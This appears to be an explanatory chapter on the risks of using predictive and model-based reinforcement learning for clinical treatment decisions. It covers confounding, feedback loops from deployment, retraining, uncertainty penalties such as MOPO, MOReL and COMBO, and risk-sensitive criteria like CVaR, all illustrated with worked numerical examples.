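The best-known medical case comes from a mid-1990s American project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

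Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Their predicted risk was therefore their risk with intensive care, and a hospital that used that prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

The researchers could have corrected the neural networks' mistake about asthma, but they rejected them because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, perhaps about pregnant women. They used logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake, but they could fix it by changing one coefficient.

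Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a newer type of model that shows each variable's contribution as a curve. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but only after noticing a problem with it. Deleting the asthma curve may also leave part of the effect attached to wheezing, another of the 46 variables.

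*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a later talk by Caruana (2022), described the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer needs to know how many people with asthma will die under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit one of them needs to know the patient's risk without that care.

### How the new policy exposes errors

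A change in treatment policy can cause harm in at least five ways. The new policy may put patients in situations the records don't cover, or the planner may select the treatments that the model overrates most. A hidden confounder may no longer relate to treatment as it did before, staff may change how they monitor patients, and the policy's results may appear to confirm it.

A policy can move outside the range of the recorded data even when each of its doses is common. Giving a septic patient a litre of fluid over four hours is common. A policy that does this at every decision for two days gives 12 litres, and the records will contain few comparable patients because doctors stopped much earlier. The model still produces a forecast, but it is extrapolating from patients who received far less fluid. A check that each dose is common in the records, or a penalty for leaving the data, would miss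 this unless the model's patient state included the total fluid given so far.

The planner can also do harm with treatments that do appear in the data. Suppose a common treatment has a mortality of 20%, estimated from 10,000 patients. Twelve rare drug combinations each have a true mortality of 25%, and the records contain 25 patients for each. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of the twelve will look better than the common treatment, and the best-looking one will have, on average, only about 3 deaths, or 12%. A planner that relies on these estimates will then recommend a treatment with a predicted mortality of about 12% and a true mortality of 25%. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. A test on held-out records is unlikely to reveal it, because the twelve combinations together account for only 3% of patients and their errors largely cancel out.

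The 200 patients are an example of a hidden confounder whose link with treatment changes when the policy changes. Unrecorded agreements not to escalate care are another. Suppose a model trained on records that omit these agreements has learned that withholding vasopressors is deadly. If a hospital relies on the model and gives vasopressors earlier to all patients without such agreements, it will save far fewer lives than the model predicts, because those patients were never as close to death as the ones whose families had agreed not to escalate care.

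### When testing becomes routine

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much the ordering of laboratory tests reveals about patients. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

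For example, among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived for three years. Among those tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived that long, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count. The 4 a.m. patients did worse because, as Agniel and colleagues explain, doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, not because the hour of the test affects health.

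Suppose a hospital introduces a treatment model and, to supply it with data, starts ordering a full set of blood tests for every patient every four hours. A test at 4 a.m. no longer indicates that a doctor was worried, but a model trained on the old records may still treat it as a danger sign and recommend aggressive treatment for patients who don't need it.

Less testing can make a model underestimate risk. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model assigned these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. If a hospital cut back on testing to save money, some very sick patients would go untested and get the same low score.

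The study by Agniel and colleagues covered all kinds of patients, including those at routine check-ups, and predicted survival over years. The effect on a forecast for the next few hours in intensive care could be larger or smaller.

### Predictions that produce their own evidence

After deployment, a model's predictions influence the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would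 benefit more from it.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 patients of each type.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients can die while the model appears to become more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if everyone used to receive a treatment that harms nobody, and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall, regardless of how well the model performed on past records. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations, which did not assume extreme treatment effects, included harmful policy changes that raised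 the AUROC by more than 0.1.

A successful model can appear less accurate after deployment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns of low blood pressure within the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluid and hydrocortisone, the pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore withdraw a helpful model and keep a harmful one.

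Calibration is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect. For the 200 patients, a calibration check would have shown 30% mortality against a forecast of 18%. Staff could have concluded from this that something had changed, but not what, since a run of sicker patients could produce the same result.

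Retraining the model can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. For patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The hospital therefore doesn't offer them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. The hospital is unlikely to notice anything odd, because even if the chance of survival really were 9%, a group of 20 such patients would include no survivors about 15% of the time. The hospital also wouldn't learn that ECMO had improved in the meantime.

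Some of these patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that a prophecy can prevent learning even when it does not change the outcome. Unavoidable and avoidable deaths look the same in the data, so nobody finds out how many lives ECMO could have saved.

### A model limited to observed care

One way to avoid these problems is to make narrower claims. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on MIMIC-IV but used it to study hospital capacity instead of drug doses. Simulated patients compete for beds and staff, and the researchers vary the number of beds, the order in which staff handle tasks, and the speed of transfers out of the unit.

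The model ranks patients well by their risk of dying in hospital (AUROC 0.937), and its simulated stays average 2.92 days, close to the recorded 2.80. However, even under past care, its simulations greatly overestimate how many patients start breathing support within 14 days (44.2%, compared with 29.7% of real patients).

Li and colleagues state that the model has learned associations under historical care, not causal effects. They report how capacity affects admissions, waiting times and the use of beds and staff, but do not estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. This restriction is sensible because if staff attend to the sickest patients first, short waits will go with high mortality in the records, and a naive simulation might make delays look safe.

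The restriction does not entirely remove the problem, because delays can also change how much care patients need later. With few staff, handling urgent tasks first cut urgent queueing by 13.4 hours per patient in the main simulation. The benefit shrank by 4.4 hours when each completed support task updated the patient's history. So even an estimate of queueing depends partly on how patients respond to care, which the model is least able to predict under a new policy.

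### What retraining repairs and what it conceals

The obvious response to a policy change is to retrain the model on data from the new policy. The hospital that stopped treating now has records of 200 untreated patients, of whom 30% died. Because nobody was treated, severity no longer influences the choice of treatment, so retraining corrects the model's forecast of mortality without treatment to 30%.

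But the new records include no treated patients, so the only estimate of the death rate with treatment is still the old 33%, although the true figure is 22.5%. The retrained model compares 30% with 33% and again recommends treating nobody. Pooling the old and new records gives 78 deaths among 300 untreated patients, or 26%, which makes withholding treatment look even better. As more untreated patients arrive, this figure approaches 30% but never reaches 33%. The model's forecasts are now correct every year, but treating everyone would prevent 15 deaths in every 200 patients.

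Retraining corrects errors only about treatments that patients still receive. If the model overestimates a treatment's benefit, doctors use the treatment, patients do worse than predicted, and retraining lowers the estimate. The rare drug combination with a predicted mortality of 12% would soon turn out to have a mortality of about 25%, but finding this out would harm the patients who received it. If the model underestimates a treatment's benefit, doctors stop using it, so there are no new data to correct the error.

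Researchers study such loops under the name *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the basic idea with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on D(θ) produces new parameters, which change the data again. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple version in which each new prediction is

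fₜ₊₁ = (c + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

Here c is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and β measures how strongly the prediction changes the outcome. The coefficient β is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones. The analyst chooses δ ≥ 0, a penalty on large predictions. Retraining converges only if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

For example, suppose 40% of a group of patients would develop low blood pressure without a warning system, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the actual risk by half a point (β = −0.5, with no penalty). The first model, trained on old records, predicts 40%. Staff respond, and only 20% of patients develop low blood pressure. The retrained model predicts 20%, staff relax, and the rate rises to 30%. With further retraining, the rate falls to 25%, rises to 27.5%, and eventually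 settles at 26.7%.

At that point the forecast is accurate, but it no longer shows the original risk. If a manager concludes that these patients are at only moderate risk and switches off the warnings, the rate will return to 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining after successful treatment can make a model underestimate the risk for future patients who do not receive that treatment.

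In principle, an analyst could recover the hidden figure from three successive models. The predictions went from 40% to 20% and then to 30%. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = 10/(−20) = −0.5, so c = 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40%. Hardt proves that this works if the effect of predictions stays the same, and shows that it can fail if the effect drifts. Hospital staff may well start to trust or ignore a warning system over time, which would change the effect. The proof also requires that every type of patient keeps appearing in the data. If a hospital used a pneumonia model to send people with asthma home and recorded only inpatient deaths, those patients would be missing from the data and the condition would not hold.

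Hardt also distinguishes a *stable* predictor, which retraining leaves unchanged, from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest prediction error on the data it helps produce. Neither term refers to patients' health, and the model that recommends treating nobody is stable.

Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could weaken the ECMO loop, but it would backfire for the 200 patients. It would bring back the forecast of 18% by discounting the only records in which treatment did not depend on severity.

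To learn that the abandoned treatment works, the hospital would have to give it to some patients for reasons unrelated to how sick they look. If it assigned the treatment by coin toss, it would need about 540 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22.5% and 30% mortality. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend evaluating the model with cluster-randomised trials, in which chance determines which doctors or units can see its predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take several years, during which patients and medical practice may change enough to make the model out of date.

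## Measuring model uncertainty and avoiding what the model does not know

In an earlier example, a planner chose a rare drug combination because only 3 of its 25 recorded patients had died (12%), although its true mortality was 25%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. The common treatment had a mortality of 20% among 10,000 patients, so its interval runs only from 19% to 21%. A planner that used *pessimism*, valuing each action at the low end of what the data allow, would have compared mortalities of 31% and 21% and chosen the common treatment. Pessimism works only if the planner has a good estimate of how wrong the model could be.

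### Chance and lack of knowledge

The records show the overall death rate to within a percentage point, but nobody can tell in advance which 2,000 of the 10,000 patients will die. Researchers call this chance variation between similar patients *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as not knowing the death rate for the rare combination, comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data reduces.

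An *ensemble* estimates both. It consists of several models, each trained on a different random sample of the same patients. Suppose five models predict our septic patient's blood pressure after a modest increase in norepinephrine as 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74, and each gives a variance of 64 for differences between patients. The total variance is

average of the variances + variance of the averages = 64 + 8 = 72

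The 8 is the epistemic part. For an unusually high dose, the models might predict 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The average is still 70, but the epistemic part rises to 200.

With a Bayesian neural network, an analyst can draw many sets of weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random parts of one network at each prediction. A Gaussian process gives the variance directly, using the formula described earlier. That formula depends on the states and treatments in the records but not on the outcomes, so once the kernel is fixed, surprising outcomes do not make the model less certain.

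Any of these estimates can be too low. Models in an ensemble usually share a design and most of their data, so they may err in the same direction when they extrapolate. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared a common ensemble-based estimate with the model's actual error on two simulated robot tasks and found that it predicted the error poorly. In medicine, *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that using an ensemble cut a patient simulator's one-step error by about 1.9%. This shows that averaging several models helps slightly, but it does not show that the models disagree most where their predictions are wrong.

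### From one step to a whole rollout

A model's 90% intervals are calibrated for one step if they contain the next measurement 90% of the time. One-step calibration is not enough for a three-day rollout of 18 steps, because if the errors were independent, all 18 intervals would contain the true value only about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸).

Errors at different steps are often related, which makes the final prediction much less certain. Suppose the error in the predicted change in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 1 mm Hg per step, and the errors add up. If they are independent, the standard deviation after 18 steps is √18, or about 4.2 mm Hg. If they all come from misjudging how strongly this man responds to norepinephrine, the same error recurs at every step and the standard deviation is 18 mm Hg. You can't distinguish these cases by testing one-step predictions, because the standard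 deviation after one step is 1 mm Hg in both.

A planner that picks an ensemble member at random for each step treats the models' errors as random noise, so they partly cancel out. Using one member for a whole rollout and comparing rollouts from different members preserves the effect of a persistent error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that penalize uncertainty one point at a time, because they overlook how uncertainty about the dynamics affects the long-term return. Fan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty over whole trajectories as part of the evidence medical world models need before clinical use.

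### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is the estimated error of the model, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality is a sum of errors, one for each simulated step. If u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and treatment, and λ is large enough, the penalties add up to at least as much as the model could have overstated the return. The penalized return is then a lower bound on the true one, and the policy π̂ that maximizes it satisfies

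V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π

V is the true expected return, and ε(π) is the total discounted model uncertainty under policy π. If π is the clinicians' policy, ε(π) should be small because the records cover that policy well. The new policy should therefore be at most slightly worse than theirs.

The theoretical value of λ is very high. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so misassigning 1% of the probability is penalized by 0.99, almost the maximum reward for one step. Users therefore choose λ themselves. In the following invented example, doctors choose a norepinephrine dose once, and the reward is the predicted percentage of patients who survive.

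| Dose | Predicted survival | u | Penalized, λ = 1 | Penalized, λ = 1.5 | Penalized, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (usual care) | 70 | 1 | 69 | 68.5 | **67** |
| Medium | 74 | 3 | 71 | **69.5** | 65 |
| High | 80 | 8 | **72** | 68 | 56 |

The planner recommends the high dose if λ is below 1.2, the medium dose between 1.2 and 2, and the low dose above 2. If u is an accurate standard error, λ = 1.64 gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval and leads to the medium dose. If the true standard errors are twice u, the same caution requires λ = 3.3 and leads to the low dose. Yu and colleagues note in the COMBO paper that researchers often choose settings like λ by trying out the resulting policies, which a hospital cannot safely do.

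MOPO's practical version also lacks the error estimate that its theory requires. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this as a measure of chance variation, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically measuring disagreement between models. The difference could change a patient's treatment, because a penalty on chance variation discourages a well-studied drug whose effects vary between patients but may not discourage a rarely used drug for which the models make confident but conflicting predictions.

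### MOReL: ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard limit by counting a state-treatment pair as known only if the model's predicted next-state distribution is guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the true one. If a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, stays there and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. MOPO's penalty instead grows with the model's uncertainty, so a policy can take a few uncertain actions and then return to states where the model is less uncertain.

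If the starting states are modelled correctly and κ equals the largest possible reward R, the return in this pessimistic model exceeds the true return by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.02, this is 396, although returns must lie between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore as uninformative here as the original simulation lemma. A further term, which limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one, depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair. If the best treatment is unknown at the first decision, the guarantee is also uninformative.

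In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and mark a pair as unknown if any two of the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. The user has to choose this threshold, as with λ in MOPO.

### COMBO: lowering imagined values

COMBO avoids estimating uncertainty. It extends conservative Q-learning, a model-free method that lowers the value of actions missing from the data, to the states that a model imagines. Each update changes the estimated value of a treatment to

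Q(s, a) = usual update − β[ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / d_f(s, a)

Here ρ is the pair's frequency in the policy's imagined rollouts, d is its frequency in the records, and d_f is its frequency in the mixture of the two used for training. Suppose a pair makes up 4% of the imagined rollouts and 1% of the records. In an equal mixture it makes up 2.5%, so its value falls by β(4 − 1)/2.5 = 1.2β. If the percentages were reversed, its value would rise by 1.2β.

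Yu and colleagues prove that if β is large enough, COMBO's estimate of a policy's value, averaged over starting states, does not exceed the true value. Under further conditions, the learned policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. Because the first guarantee holds only on average, COMBO may still overestimate a treatment's value for a particular group of patients.

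All three methods were developed on simulated robots. COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 standard datasets. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty for real robots.

### When every model agrees on the wrong answer

These methods offer little protection against hidden confounding. Suppose the 200 identical records described earlier were 200,000, in the same proportions. Mortality would still look higher with treatment (33%) than without (18%), although the true figures are 22.5% if doctors treat everyone and 30% if they treat nobody.

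With this much data, the ensemble's predictions for untreated patients would typically differ from 18% by about 0.12 percentage points, but the true error is 12 points. For treated patients, the predictions would vary by about 0.15 points. MOPO would therefore penalize treatment slightly more than no treatment, and no value of λ would make it recommend treatment.

MOReL would mark both options as known, and COMBO would have plenty of examples of both. MOPO's guarantee also fails because u is no longer an upper bound on the true error, and the recommended policy does clearly worse than the doctors' own decisions. More data make this worse because they shrink the penalty but not the error.

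### Delphic uncertainty

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure for this problem. It defines a *compatible world* as a full account of the hidden factor, including how it influences doctors' choices and patients' outcomes, that reproduces the recorded data. The 200 records fit at least two such worlds, the hospitals compared earlier. The treatment helps in one and does harm in the other, where doctors decide by coin toss.

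*Delphic uncertainty* is the variance of a treatment's estimated value across these worlds. The total variance then has three parts:

Var(Q) = chance variation + lack of data + disagreement between worlds

The first two parts are averages over the compatible worlds. The third remains even with unlimited data. In one world, mortality among the 200 patients is 22.5% if everyone gets the treatment and 30% if nobody does. In the other, it is 33% with treatment and 18% without. Considering both worlds corrects the ensemble's false confidence, but it doesn't show which one is real. A planner that considered only the worst case for each option would still withhold the treatment, since 30% is lower than 33%.

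Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues approximate them by training 10 to 15 networks with different assumptions about the hidden factor. They subtract λ times the variance across these networks from conservative Q-learning's value estimates. A model-based method could subtract the same penalty from the reward.

In a sepsis simulation where the data omitted whether patients had diabetes, delphic uncertainty did not fall as the data grew. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

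Pace and colleagues then used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern, Switzerland. Each hour, the policy chose fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither, and it received rewards for avoiding circulatory failure. They hid up to 14 variables, including age, weight and diagnoses, during training but restored them to estimate each policy's value. The table shows these estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals over ten training runs. Confounding strength is the largest ratio between two patients' probabilities of receiving a given treatment when the patients differ only in the hidden variables.

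| Hidden variables | Confounding strength | Imitating clinicians | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 ± 0.9 | 65.9 ± 1.0 | 64.7 ± 1.0 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |

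The penalty helped when confounding was strong and made little difference when it was weak. This is good evidence that the method can detect confounders the researchers hid on purpose, but weaker evidence that it can detect those nobody recorded, which could bias both the policies and the estimates of their value. The intervals reflect only differences between training runs, not the uncertainty of estimating a policy's value from past patients.

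Six clinicians also compared treatments for 45 synthetic patient courses on which the methods disagreed, without knowing which method had recommended each one. They generally preferred the delphic policy to imitation when much of the context was missing, but preferred imitation when they had more context. The researchers built the courses by sampling each variable at random, so some patients may have been unrealistic, and the clinicians judged expected rather than observed outcomes.

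### Recent medical applications

MOPO reached medicine early. Shiranthika (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, combined it with conservative Q-learning to plan doses for colon cancer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, developed a version for treatment plans that depend on a patient's full history. At decision k, the penalized reward is

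r̃ₖ(hₖ, aₖ) = r̂ₖ(hₖ, aₖ) − cₖΓₖ(hₖ, aₖ)

Here hₖ is the history, and cₖ sets the strength of the penalty. With high probability, Γₖ must be at least as large as the distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities. If the dynamics follow a Gaussian process, Γₖ is proportional to the standard deviation of the process's prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, whereas many earlier results covered only average performance during training. They report that POLAR outperformed existing methods on synthetic data and on MIMIC-III. The theory assumes that the recorded history contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, so it does not cover the 200 patients.

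*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) measures how unfamiliar each recorded pair of state and treatment is by its average distance to the 10 nearest pairs in the data, instead of training an ensemble. Its model-free method, Geo-IQL, leaves the reward unchanged for the 30% of pairs closest to their neighbours and reduces it for the rest, with larger reductions at greater distances. The table compares Geo-IQL with and without this penalty on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with 25 possible treatments.

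| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated value compared with clinicians' choices | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Deviation from clinicians' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |

Wanjari takes the positive estimated value as a sign that the policy improves on clinicians' decisions. But the estimate comes from the method's own value function, so it is not independent evidence of better outcomes. Agreement in the last steps is also hard to interpret because it includes the final treatments of patients who died. The penalty is questionable because it applies only to pairs in the records and reduces the reward for 70% of them, which could include good care for patients with unusual conditions.

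### The cost of caution

In the dose example, strong pessimism results in usual care. This makes sense if usual care is good, but it would also happen if the high dose really saved 10 more patients in every 100. Pessimism can also favor more aggressive treatment. If doctors nearly always give a certain group of patients high doses, the low dose is the uncertain option and gets the larger penalty.

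The quality of past decisions limits what a pessimistic policy can learn. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for a simulated four-legged robot. The learned policy scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained controller and 1,001 with data from random movements.

As in the ECMO example, pessimism can also prevent a hospital from learning about uncertain treatments, because a policy that avoids them collects no data about them. A larger penalty on uncertainty would protect patients from a harmful treatment but could keep them from a useful one indefinitely.

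### Simpler safeguards

The simplest way to stay close to current practice is to imitate it. For the 200 patients, an imitation policy without access to their severity would treat half of them at random. Mortality would be 26.25%, slightly worse than the doctors' 25.5% but better than the 30% from treating nobody. In the Bern experiment, imitation did about as well as conservative Q-learning when all 14 variables were hidden, and worse when none were.

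*Policy constraints* allow some improvement on past practice. Batch-constrained Q-learning is limited to treatments that clinicians chose reasonably often in similar states. Other methods penalize the distance between the new policy and the clinicians' policy. These constraints do not solve the problem of the 200 patients, half of whom got the treatment, because treating and not treating are both common enough to be allowed.

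A system can also offer several treatments with nearly equal value. *Clinician-in-the-loop decision making*, which Sun and Tang cite, calls this a near-optimal *set-valued policy*. One rule is to include every treatment that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) max Q(s, a′)

where ζ is the loss in value the user will accept. If four treatments have predicted survival of 80%, 79.6%, 79.1% and 72%, a margin of 2% includes the first three. The clinician can then choose between them using information missing from the chart. When planning several steps ahead, the system also has to predict which option clinicians will choose, and the cautious assumption is the worst one in the set.

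This approach still depends on accurate values. For the 200 patients, the model predicts 82% survival without treatment and 67% with it, so treatment, the better option, would enter the set only if the margin were more than 18%. With a smaller margin, a clinician who saw only the set would not know that treatment was worth considering.

The system could instead *defer*, giving no recommendation when its uncertainty is too high. This makes sense where clinicians are likely to do better than the model. MOReL's test for unknown pairs could determine when to defer, but an ensemble that varies by only 0.12 points would not trigger deferral for the 200 patients. Delphic uncertainty could trigger it if the set of compatible worlds included one in which the treatment works.

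## What risk-sensitive control optimises

The penalties and limits described so far guard against gaps in what a model has learned. Even with a perfect model, outcomes would still vary by chance between similar patients, and a planner that maximises the average return ignores this variation. Suppose every patient under one policy spends 20 of the next 30 days at home, while under another, 80% of patients spend 25 days at home and the other 20% die in hospital. Both policies average 20 days at home, but few people would consider them equally good.

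If the return records only survival, with a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting, a policy's average return equals its probability of survival. Any criterion under which a higher chance of survival is always better then ranks policies in the same order as the average does. Risk-sensitive control can change the choice of policy only if the return also reflects something else, such as disability or days in hospital.

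### One choice, several criteria

Treatment A scores 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while treatment B always scores 8. The table compares them under the main criteria. G is the return, and the settings for each criterion are invented.

| Criterion | What the planner maximises | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[G] | 9 | 8 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.2 | E[G] − λVar(G) | 7.2 | 8 |
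| Exponential utility, β = 0.2 | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)] | 7.5 | 8 |
| Value at risk, α = 25% | the highest g for which P(G < g) ≤ α | 10 | 8 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | the highest value, over all b, of b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α | 6 | 8 |
| Chance constraint | E[G], provided that P(G < 5) ≤ 5% | ruled out | 8 |
| Constrained decision process | E[G], provided that E[C] ≤ 0.4 | ruled out | 8 |
| Robust planning | the lowest E[G] over a set of models | 7.5 | 8 |

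*Mean minus variance* penalises outcomes above the mean as well as those below it. A third treatment that scores 8 for 90% of patients and 18 for the rest has the same mean and variance as A. Like A, it therefore ranks below B, although no patient does worse on it than on B. If survival scores 1 and death 0, the criterion ranks certain death above a 10% chance of survival when λ exceeds 1.11.

*Exponential utility*, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced in 1972, gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, but easier to handle mathematically than that formula, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. It ranks B above A once β exceeds about 0.15. This threshold has no obvious clinical meaning and changes with the units of the score.

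*Value at risk* is the score at the edge of the worst 25% of cases. It does not measure how bad those cases are, so A's value at risk would still be 10 if failure scored −1,000. It is also hard to optimise because it is not convex, according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018).

*CVaR* is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 25% of cases under A are the 10% that score 0 and another 15% that score 10, so they average 6. In the formula, b is a cut-off and E[max(b − G, 0)] is the average shortfall below it. With b = 10, the average shortfall is 1, which gives 10 − 1/0.25 = 6. For any α of at least 10%, A scores 10 − 1/α. B is therefore better when α is below 50%, A is better when it is above 50%, and they are equal at 50%. At α = 100%, CVaR is the plain average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible outcome.

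A *chance constraint* limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are. A *constrained decision process* limits the average of a separate harm C. In the table, C is days on dialysis, and each failure of A causes five days, or an average of 0.5 per patient. Limiting the average still allows severe harm to a few patients. For example, an average limit of half an hour of dangerously low blood glucose per patient would be met if 5% of patients had ten hours each and the rest had none.

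*Robust planning* replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones and assumes the worst of them. In the table, A's failure rate lies between 5% and 25%, and B wins because the upper limit is above 20%. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state and treatment usually has its own set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities, which researchers call a rectangular set. The planner then works backwards as before, but with the least favourable probabilities at each step:

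Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′) max Q(s′, a′), with P in U(s, a)

The pessimistic comparison of 31% and 21% mortality in the drug combination example was a one-step case of this method.

CVaR is the most common of these criteria in recent work, partly because α is easy to explain. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) motivates it with a treatment plan that improves the average outcome but harms a minority. This harm lowers CVaR only if the harmed patients end up among the worst cases. For example, if 25% of patients score 0 under either plan, a drop from 9 to 6 in another group does not change CVaR at the 25% level.

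### Risk over the whole course or at each step

A *static* risk measure applies once, to the return over the whole course of treatment. A *nested* measure applies again at every step. For CVaR, the nested version is

V(s) = max { R(s, a) + γ CVaR[V(s′)] }

where the maximum runs over treatments a. This is ordinary dynamic programming with CVaR in place of the average over next states.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that the two can disagree. The following example uses the paper's numbers in an invented medical setting. A drug works for 90% of patients, who score 2. The other 10% then face a decision about surgery. Without surgery they score 0, and with it 90% of them score 1 and 10% score −2.

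With α = 10%, the worst 10% of cases at the start are the patients for whom the drug fails. They average 0 without surgery and 0.7 with it, so the best plan includes surgery. But if the drug fails and the doctors recalculate CVaR for the rest of the course, the worst 10% of cases are now the patients whose surgery goes wrong, so surgery scores −2 and no surgery scores 0. Surgery no longer looks best, even though the doctors had already allowed for the drug failing. Researchers call this *time inconsistency*.

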